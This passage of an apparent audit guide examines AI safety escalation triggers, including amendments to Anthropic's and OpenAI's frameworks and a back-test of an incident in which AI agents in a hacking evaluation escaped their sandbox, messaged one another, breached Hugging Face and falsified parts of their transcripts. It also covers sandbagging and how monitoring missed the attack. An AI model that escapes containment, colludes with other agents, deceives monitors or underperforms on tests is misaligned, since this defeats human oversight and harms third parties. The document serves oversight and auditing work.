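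Developers can also check for sandbagging in ordinary use, because models don't distinguish tests from real requests perfectly. Suppose a model underperforms whenever it classifies a request as a test, and it classifies 80% of real tests and 15% of ordinary requests that way. It would fail often enough in ordinary use for the developer to compare those failures with its successes on similar work. This check would not catch a model like Oak, whose cue for underperforming was specific to one kind of task.

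Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable each test is alongside its results. For a trigger, the policy should also state what happens when recognition makes the results unusable. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, which examines whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions, for an Anthropic model because the model so often mentioned being tested. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and criticises Anthropic for treating the outcome as a procedural footnote. Anthropic did disclose it, so this was not selective reporting. But if a policy requires a response only to a bad result, an evaluator's refusal to give one will not activate the trigger. The policy should treat the question as unresolved and keep the stricter safeguards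 in place until someone can run a test whose results the evaluator will vouch for.

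## Who may change, suspend or conceal a trigger

A developer whose model has reached a threshold can still avoid the consequence by changing the rule. For example, if a policy requires extra safeguards at a 40-hour time horizon, but managers may raise the threshold to 60 hours on the day a model scores 45, the policy binds them only while they agree with it. An audit of a trigger should therefore cover who can amend it, suspend it or keep its terms secret.

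Developers do need to amend triggers. Tests saturate, indicators lose their link to the risk, and drafters find that their wording covers cases they never had in mind. Five questions help an auditor tell a justified correction from a convenient one:

| Question | Suggests a correction | Suggests convenience |
|---|---|---|
| When did the change come? | Long before any model neared the line | Shortly before a model would have crossed it |
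| What reason did the developer give? | A fault in one part of the trigger, which the change repairs | A general wish for flexibility, or no reason |
| What evidence is new? | Test results or incidents that outsiders can examine | Only the cost of complying |
| Who approved it? | Someone with no stake in the release | The managers who want the release |
| What happens to pending decisions? | The old rule still governs them | The new rule lets a waiting model through |

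An auditor who looks only at timing can be misled. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework on February 24, 2026. On the same day, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. Those limits concern domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal force, which the framework does not cover, so the shared date is weak evidence that the two events are connected.

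### Two early amendments at Anthropic

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed its own lapses. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that one round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy called for. The new version of the policy extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.

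Anthropic missed a deadline and then doubled the interval, which invites suspicion, but it disclosed the lapse and gave a relevant reason for the change, that the short interval had led to rushed tests. Anthropic said it dropped the buffer because nobody could yet estimate the right size with confidence. This reason is weaker, since uncertainty about a safety margin is usually a reason to make it larger.

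Anthropic made the second amendment on May 14, 2025, in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It concerned ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass harm. The previous version had excused Anthropic from protecting model weights against one group of insiders, highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excused it from protecting them against any insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

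Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect later that month. It had published a marked-up comparison of the two versions and explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards, not from theft. This explanation is specific and plausible, but Anthropic cited no new evidence and relaxed the standard less than three weeks before the standard first applied. An auditor should ask whether the company could have met the old wording in time. If it could not, a model's release on schedule may have depended on the amendment.

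### The pause commitment

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would also pause training if the model being trained was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the February rewrite, replaced this trigger with promises that depend on competitors. These promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

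The old commitment had an exception too. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The two policies compare as follows:

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes it has lost its lead |
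| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival lacks them | May lower its safeguards, while urging the US government to regulate | No duty to delay |

Anthropic could have proceeded under either version, so the last row differs less than the headlines suggested. But strong safeguards used to be the default, and Anthropic needed a reason to lower them. Now it has to delay only if it has evidence about its rivals.

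Anthropic will often lack that evidence, as it concedes in the policy. Suppose four rivals are close behind, and each independently has a 70% chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence of good safeguards. The chance that all four do so is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24%. In the other 76% of cases the second row does not apply, even if all four companies are careful. Anthropic also decides for itself when it has lost its lead, so it has the power to suspend the commitment in the first row.

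Anthropic (2026) explained in an announcement that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also been inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the highest level of security might be impossible for a company acting alone. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

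These reasons do not all support the same change. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the tests, and version 2.2 already required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. The argument for dropping the pause has to rest on competition. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. That may be true, but it concerns the effects of pausing, not how dangerous the models are.

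A board member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who has his crew tie him up because he knows he will want to give in once he hears the Sirens. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had a similar purpose when he helped develop such policies in 2023. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were meant to force developers to work urgently on safeguards. A commitment that gives way when competition intensifies puts less pressure on a developer when it is most tempted to proceed.

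Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that almost every Anthropic employee he had asked described the policy as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. The footnote is a partial answer to this objection, but Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was.

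Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise a company will not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models every three to six months and explain why it is continuing. If the explanation relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too, it must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

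Williams and Freund are right about honesty, but the old arrangement had one advantage for an auditor. Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception to proceed without the required safeguards, and an auditor could have questioned that as a distinct event. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can proceed by default and explain itself in a long report, which Williams and Freund expect to attract less attention than a pause.

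### Thresholds that disappeared

The argument about the pause drew attention away from other changes. Listing each earlier commitment with what became of it makes them easier to see:

| Earlier commitment | What version 3.0 did | Specific reason in the policy or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ASL-3 safeguards | Kept it | – |
| Pause without adequate safeguards | Made delay depend on competitors | A lone pause could make the world less safe |
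| Protect the most dangerous models from theft by states | Made it a recommendation to the whole industry | Too hard for one company |
| Act when a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Removed it and kept a higher threshold | None |
| Work out whether cyber ability needs a threshold | Removed it | None |
| Cover nuclear and radiological weapons | Removed it | None |

The timing of the rewrite is most awkward for the research threshold. On February 10, two weeks earlier, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If Anthropic had been unable to rule it out, version 2.2 would have required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

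Version 3.0 removed that threshold just as it became hard to stay below. Judged by the five questions in the first table, this change looks more like convenience than any other in the rewrite. Its practical effect was smaller than it seems, because Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for each model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day. But the change did remove the duty to argue that the risk was acceptable.

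Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised "ongoing assessment" of cyber operations but set no threshold for them. Version 3.0 dropped the subject, and Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer thought cyber risks were likely to be catastrophic. The policy's definition of catastrophe fits that guess, since its examples are threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems.

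In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which could complete the simulated attack on a corporate network. An auditor would want to know what the company's tests had shown by February 24 about the cyber ability of its unreleased models. If the tests already showed a large jump, Anthropic needed to explain the deletion. If they did not, it still had reason to reconsider the deletion in April, but none of its changelogs up to July mentions a cyber threshold.

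### When a clarification changes the answer

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 8, making five versions in 134 days. Some of the changes strengthened oversight. Since April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports, though not the thresholds. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

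On May 26 Anthropic rewrote its higher biological threshold. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make novel weapons. Anthropic said that, read literally, this already included many models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires that a model be able to replace the expertise of a world-leading specialist throughout the design and use of a weapon. There might be only hundreds of such specialists.

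ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company terms, reports that Anthropic described this as a clarification. But suppose a model halves the time a well-funded team needs, while the team must still recruit a leading specialist. A reader could easily conclude that this model meets the old wording, but it clearly doesn't meet the new one. In another respect the trigger became stricter, because the weapon now only has to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, where previously the harm had to be far worse. The new text also suggests comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed comparison is an improvement, because otherwise each new model would have to beat its predecessors to meet the trigger.

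The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often:

| Version | What it takes to fire |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | A model can do the job of an entry-level researcher (lower threshold) or dramatically speed up AI progress (higher threshold) |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of progress into one |
| April 2026 | Progress is, or will be, twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, plausibly because of automation |
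| July 2026 | Progress is, or will be, twice as fast as that *and* twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation |

Under the July version, the threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The July addition matters when progress would be slowing without AI's help. Suppose Anthropic's models used to improve by 16 points a year on some index and now improve by 18, but would improve by only 8 without AI's help. The current rate meets the trigger under the April wording, because it is 2.25 times the rate without AI, but not under the July wording, because it is only 1.13 times the old rate.

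Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace might simply continue. This reason is coherent, and the company described the example that prompted the change. In that example, though, AI is already responsible for more than half of all progress, and a new supply of chips could quickly end the slowdown. Anthropic also made the change in the same month that it found Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold. It could have removed any doubt by reporting the result under both wordings. The choice of wording makes little difference for METR's November estimate, because the central figure is below the threshold under both.

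### OpenAI's rewrite during the Astra decision

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework while it was deciding whether a model, Astra, had reached the framework's Critical cyber level. On August 7, 2026, it could not rule this out. By August 18 it was rewriting the framework, and on September 1 it designated Astra as Critical.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports OpenAI's explanation that most of its framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. Astra's test results and an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the Hugging Face model hub during testing had both shown this. The evidence was new and serious, which counts in favour of the rewrite.

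OpenAI also now uses software that checks the model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI applied it to all of Astra's work with tools from August 7 and made it compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

This monitoring rule is itself an escalation trigger, and it may have the same flaw that led to its creation. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. The new rule still depends on OpenAI's estimate of whether a model is as capable as Sol, so if the company underestimates another model, the monitoring may again be absent when it is needed. Requiring monitoring for every training run above a certain size would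 avoid this, but OpenAI would also have to monitor some harmless models.

Stricter monitoring does not show what happened to the Critical threshold. Constantin describes a rewrite in progress, so an auditor examining the September 1 decision should ask OpenAI for the exact text it applied and the date that text took effect. The auditor should look especially closely at the required safeguards, because in April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified them for the Critical level. A company that fills this gap while a Critical model is waiting can define the requirement as whatever it has already built. Those measures may be good, but the trigger would have had no influence on which ones the company chose.

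### Criteria that the public cannot see

The US government reviews frontier models under criteria it has not published. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the White House finalised the framework for these reviews by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework was still confidential. Participation is voluntary, and neither the government nor a company has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Astra had gone through the review process, which he called "productive".

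There is a good case for keeping some test questions and exact cut-offs secret. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass or fail them, and one that knows the cut-off can aim just below it. A detailed test of weapons knowledge could also help an attacker.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from discovering that a trigger is badly designed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to release the framework, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the indicator tracks the danger, whether two companies faced the same standard, or whether any result would have led the government to object.

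This secrecy seems to keep the criteria from the wrong people. It prevents gaming only if developers do not know the criteria, but they take part in the reviews and presumably learn a good deal about what the government expects. The public knows least, even though it has no model to submit and so cannot game the test.

An examination board publishes its syllabus and pass mark but keeps the questions secret. Most of a trigger can be public on the same principle:

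| Part of the trigger | Publish? |
|---|---|
| Risk and indicator | Yes |
| Measurement | The method and number of tasks, but not the tasks |
| Cut-off | Usually, unless developers could easily aim just below it |
| Person who decides | Yes |
| Consequence | Yes, including any right to contest it |
| Rule for amending | Yes |

Secret criteria can still have a verifiable date. The government could run the document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and publish the code before the first review. Changing a single character would produce a different code, and nobody could work backwards from the code to the text. An auditor with clearance could later use the code to check that the criteria had not changed after the results came in. The document should include a long random string so that nobody could find a short cut-off by testing guesses against the code. A matching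 code would prove only that the criteria had not changed, so the auditor would still have to judge whether they were any good.

### False firing and capture

When a trigger fires by mistake, secrecy makes the mistake harder to correct. If officials hold back a harmless model on confidential grounds, its developer may be unable to show that they were wrong, and its customers cannot tell whether the model was dangerous. The authority should at least publish which trigger fired, when it fired, what kind of evidence was involved and what would end the restriction. It can do this without revealing how to carry out an attack.

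A severe consequence also puts pressure on whoever takes the measurements. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's arguments against its old policy was that crossing a high threshold could bring a costly pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. Smaller steps would reduce this pressure, and Anthropic suggests in version 3.0 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured research thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A false alarm would then be less disruptive, and developers would have less reason to argue over borderline results.

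The people who know most about setting a threshold often have the most to gain from where it is set. Economists call it capture when a regulated industry steers the rules towards its own interests. Suppose three companies have models that score 50, 45 and 30 on a capability index, and the leader proposes a limit of 52. The leader gives up very little for now, and its rivals can at best draw level. A limit of 40 would stop both leading companies while the third gained on them. Each company could sincerely defend the limit that suits it.

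A low threshold can also protect incumbents. If compliance costs $30 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion and 30% for one that earns $100 million. A large company might therefore welcome a rule that also covers its small competitors, and a small company might call the same rule regulatory capture even when its own model is dangerous. So the fact that a proposer stands to gain from a threshold doesn't show that the threshold is in the wrong place.

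A regulator that receives a proposed limit of 52 should ask how the proposer's own models score, including unreleased ones, before debating the number, because those scores are the most useful information. It should also ask what level of harm a score of 52 represents, and whether the argument for that limit would be as convincing coming from a competitor. Where the body that sets a threshold can also change it later, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, lobbying can continue long after the original decision.

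### Safeguards for amendments

A marked-up comparison of every new version is the easiest safeguard to provide. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy, is available in a form that shows the August and November texts side by side, and it includes a changelog and a list of events that call for a review of the framework. On its update page, Anthropic links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which had the largest changes. In its changelog, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement.

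A marked-up text would have been hard to read in that case because almost every line was new. After a complete rewrite, a table showing what happened to each old commitment is more useful. The developer should provide it and give a reason in every row.

Summaries of policy changes can leave out the change that matters most. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it released a model that needed ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that ASL-4 was still undefined when Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3. Anthropic had recorded in its March 2025 changelog that it would no longer define the next level's evaluations in advance, but the entry for the same date on its website lists several other changes and omits this one. An auditor should therefore compare the policies themselves. The comparison should include a much older version as well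 as the immediate predecessor, because several modest edits can add up to a different threshold.

A notice period gives outsiders time to object. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, which can mean no notice. A developer could give 90 days' notice before weakening a trigger but strengthen one immediately. For a mixed change, such as the May revision of the biological threshold, the developer could apply both the old and new wordings during the 90 days and act if either threshold is met.

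A literal ban on amendments while a decision is pending would freeze a bad rule indefinitely, because a large developer almost always has a model in training. A more practical rule would tie each model to the version in force when its dangerous-capability tests began, and apply later amendments to it only if they are stricter. The notice period stops the developer from weakening the rule the day before testing starts. If Anthropic had followed this approach in July, it would have judged Claude Opus 5 by the April wording, provided that testing began before July 8.

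Tying decisions to dated versions also helps with compliance audits. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required by their RSP*, a post about Claude Mythos Preview, argues that the company missed a deadline in version 3.0, which gave it 30 days to publish a discussion of certain models in internal use. The argument depends on the wording then in force, and Anthropic revised its approach to such updates in May, so someone who read only the later text could not judge the complaint. The 30 days began when Anthropic determined that a model was covered. A deadline counted from the first day of internal use would be much easier to check.

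Strict amendment rules may lead developers to write vaguer thresholds, or none at all, because they cannot easily correct them later. The rules could also do harm when a trigger blocks an urgent security fix. An emergency suspension can deal with such cases if it expires after, say, 14 days, comes with a published reason and needs the approval of someone who is not responsible for the product. No rule can fully prevent vague or missing thresholds while frameworks remain voluntary. But the restrictions proposed here apply only to weakening a trigger, and a developer that expects to do that at short notice has not made much of a commitment.

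## How to audit a trigger, step by step

No published method covers a whole trigger audit, but several cover parts of one. The eight steps below put those parts in a workable order. In the last column, "published" means somebody has described the step as a method for evaluating AI systems, though not always for triggers. "Synthesis" means the step combines ideas from several sources and nobody has tested it in this form.

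| Step | Input | Action | Output | Typical failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the triggers | Laws, policies, contracts, alert settings | Find every preset condition that applies to the system | A dated list with an owner for each trigger | The auditor lists the famous policy and overlooks the alert settings | Synthesis |
| 2. Write each one out | The original text | Fill in the seven parts | A short record with the gaps marked | The auditor fills a gap with a guess | Synthesis |
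| 3. Trace the justification | Drafts, risk estimates, test data | Look for evidence that existed when the drafters chose each part | A reason for each part, or "none found" | The auditor accepts a reason written afterwards | Synthesis |
| 4. Back-test | Past models and incidents | Establish whether the trigger applied, whether it fired and when | Hits, misses, false alarms and unknowns | Hindsight | Synthesis |
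| 5. Run seeded tests | Known positive cases and harmless ones | Place them in front of the trigger and time the response | A success rate with an interval | The test ends when the alarm sounds | Published |
| 6. Vary scoring and assumptions | Item-level results, risk estimates | Recalculate with other defensible choices | The choices that reverse the result | A change never reaches the calculation | Published |
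| 7. Review the amendments | Every dated version | Apply old and new wording to the same cases | The changes that alter an outcome | The auditor compares only the last two versions | Synthesis |
| 8. Report | The results so far | Give each finding its scope, evidence and limits | What is established, what is not and what nobody could check | One overall grade | Published |

Even the published steps have little evidence behind them. The seeded tests come from *R-BED*, which is still an untested proposal. The reporting step draws on *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which derives 43 audit requirements from 74 studies and reports how 128 practitioners rated them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement on components that outside suppliers control. But the practitioners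 judged whether the requirements seemed relevant and practical, and nobody has yet measured whether following them improves a real audit.

### Writing the triggers out

The list should include every preset condition that could change what people do with the system. OpenAI has triggers in at least two policies. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties and uses the compute thresholds in the law. The *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could cross a threshold in one policy but not in the other. The list should also include the settings that determine when security software alerts an on-call engineer.

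California's incident-reporting duty is a good example of the second step because its wording is complicated. An auditor should start from the statute, not a summary. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes reportable incidents as those outside an evaluation, which would exclude anything a model does during a test. The statute, as quoted in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), makes an exception only for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

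| Part | California's incident trigger |
|---|---|
| Risk | Catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Indicator | Whether one of four kinds of incident has occurred |
| Measurement | The developer's own investigation |
| Cut-off | Three kinds require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk |
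| Person who decides | The developer, at first |
| Consequence | A report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Rule for amending | The legislature changes the statute |

The record already shows a weakness in the fourth kind of incident, because all its conditions have to hold at once. If an incident had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of three conditions, it would have only a 34% chance of meeting all three. Arnold and Llerena add that a developer may need a detailed investigation to know whether a model deceived it or whether risk has increased, although a report is meant to produce that information. New York and Illinois define these incidents identically, so their laws have the same problem.

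Writing a trigger out also exposes ambiguities before a decision depends on them. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied the accusation (Fortune, 2026), and the two sides read the wording of OpenAI's safety framework differently.

The third step is to find out why the drafters chose each part. An auditor of California's trigger would ask why the threshold is so high. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. Lawmakers may have wanted to reserve reporting for extreme events, but such a high threshold also meant that they had no examples of the trigger working.

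### How to run a back-test

A back-test applies a trigger to past cases. Before checking how the trigger performed, the auditor establishes which wording was in force at the time and chooses the cases. For each case, the auditor then records whether the trigger applied, whether and when it fired, and whether the required action followed. "Unknown" has to be an acceptable answer, or the auditor will guess.

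Good cases are becoming easier to find. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An auditor can use a list like this to find incidents where a trigger failed to fire, but also needs a sample of ordinary runs to measure how often it fires on harmless activity. The list includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and a trigger will probably catch a larger share of those than of the ones everybody missed.

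### The timeline of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. The set included 198 tasks that no model had solved, and some agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They escaped through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and attacked Hugging Face.

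Two reports, both published on August 26, cover these events. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest chronology, including the company's own alerts:

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team notices forbidden internet access and agents leaving messages for one another. |
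| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights on Artifactory. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the run and advise that it need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, a second alert leads staff to the compromise, and they take the server offline. |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume. |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
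| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to the agents for the first time. |
| July 11–13 | Agents take control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copy private code. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to agents' activity inside its own systems. |
| July 19, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
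| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly. |

The second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They date that board to the evening of July 8, while OpenAI records a first message at 16:01. Wijk and colleagues also note that agents had set up a less important board about five hours before the main one, so the two accounts are compatible. An auditor who took both entries to mean the same board would wrongly conclude that the accounts conflict.

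Wijk and colleagues independently confirmed how the attack unfolded, but not how OpenAI responded. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or remedies, and they did not see the company's report before publication. The alert times and the advice given on June 27 therefore come only from OpenAI's account.

### Which triggers fired

OpenAI's security alerts fired twice before the attack. On June 27 the software detected a scan of the internal network. Staff correctly traced it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other systems, but the run continued. After the July 5 alert, staff rebuilt the server, removed a shared password and blocked the routes they knew about. Evaluations resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or understand its significance, although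 the June responders had already found one.

OpenAI may not have decided in advance how staff should respond to the June alert. It is now developing rules that match kinds of model behaviour with required responses, which suggests it had no adequate rules of this sort in June. It has not published the instructions its on-call staff were following, so an auditor cannot tell whether the staff broke a rule or had none to follow.

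OpenAI lists no alert between July 5 and July 19, so its monitoring apparently never fired on the attack. The July 19 alert concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's network. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. If the auditor recorded only that monitoring fired on July 19, eight days after the first breach, the audit would wrongly imply that monitoring caught the attack late rather than missing it.

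Constantin reports that OpenAI's separate software for monitoring models' reasoning and actions was not running on the model that did most of the damage, because the company had underestimated that model. Tuning the detector would fix a trigger that failed to fire, but this trigger did not apply to the model at all, so OpenAI had to change the rule about which models to monitor.

The safety framework is harder to judge. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the High level restricts deployment, but OpenAI did not intend to release the internal research model behind most of the attack. The Critical level requires safeguards during development regardless of release plans, so that trigger applied. OpenAI's report gives no capability level for the model and no sign that the trigger fired before July 11. Without the model's test results, an auditor can't tell whether it should have fired. The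 attack also happened while OpenAI was measuring the ability this trigger depends on, and a rule that requires safeguards only after a test has shown a dangerous ability does not protect the test itself.

On August 10, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for the state's trigger, Mission Local reports. In July, Arnold and Llerena had found the legal position less clear. The conditions requiring actual harm were not met, but the exception for evaluations might not apply, because this evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. They thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to establish, and noted that nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

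Better evidence on that last point appeared 16 days after the hearing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts and had falsified small parts of about 7% of those examined. OpenAI also describes attempts to tamper with logs, but reports that none of those it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, and that there was little evidence of agents trying to fool human reviewers. The two findings may concern different copies of the record, and an auditor should check this before relying on any transcript. The findings strengthen the case that the agents used deception, but they don't settle whether fooling an automatic scorer counts as deceiving the developer, or whether the incident showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

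| Trigger | Did it apply? | Did it fire? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security alerts before the attack | Yes | Yes, on June 27 and July 5 | What staff had to do when an alert fired |
| Security alerts during the attack | Unclear | No alert on record | Whether any alert rule covered this activity |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | No, it was not running | – | How OpenAI had estimated the model's ability |
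| Safety framework, High level | Only on deployment, which OpenAI did not plan | – | The model's capability level |
| Safety framework, Critical level | Yes | No firing on record before the attack | Whether the model had reached that level |
| California's incident report | Disputed | No, according to the state | Whether officials reconsidered after August 26 |

The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries, which are also exempt from the public records law, are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the state in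 writing. This duty does not depend on proving deception, so it might have covered the July model even though the incident trigger did not.

The deadline for an incident report also depends on when the count starts. The California State Assembly's bill analysis gives 15 days from the incident, which would make the deadline July 26 if the incident began with the first breach. Counting instead from July 20, when OpenAI discovered its agents' role, would make it August 4. An auditor should take the starting point from the final statute, because if the count starts at the first breach, most of the reporting period could pass before a developer knows there is anything to report.

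OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An auditor would have to test any new wording separately, because a trigger written after the attack cannot have failed to catch it.

### Guarding against hindsight

The staff who received the June 27 alert were supervising a hacking test, in which a network scan would not be surprising. The alert looks like an obvious warning now because we know what happened in July. An auditor should ask how many similar alerts OpenAI's hacking evaluations had produced and how staff handled them. If there had been 200 and only this one came before an attack, stopping the run every time would have interrupted many tests needlessly. The decision not to stop is much harder to defend if there had been only three alerts.

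To keep the outcome from influencing reviewers, the auditor can give them the June alert along with several ordinary ones, showing only what staff could see at the time, and ask which runs they would stop. If most reviewers would have stopped the June run and let the others continue, the criticism does not depend on hindsight.

The auditor should check claims about new safeguards against incidents that the designers have not seen. OpenAI reports, for example, that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since agents had reached the internet about 76 hours before the first breach. But OpenAI improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour by studying the incident, so the incident is no longer a fair test of them.

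The claim also leaves out false alarms. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If the monitor raises such an alert on 0.5% of harmless runs, an evaluation with 20,000 of them would produce 100 false alerts and up to 50 hours of checking. Staff would probably start to dismiss alerts quickly, so a monitor that catches the July attack could still fail in practice.

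One case can reveal a fault, but it is very weak evidence of how often the fault occurs. If a detector misses the only incident in a back-test, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate still extends up to 97.5%.

### Seeded tests

A back-test depends on what happened to go wrong. In a seeded test, the auditor creates the condition deliberately, so the right answer is known in advance. The known case, or seed, depends on the trigger:

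| Trigger | Possible seed | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | A test record of a training run just above the line | The reporting team prepares a notification |
| Capability threshold | A model that the auditor knows has the dangerous ability | Evaluators place it above the cut-off |
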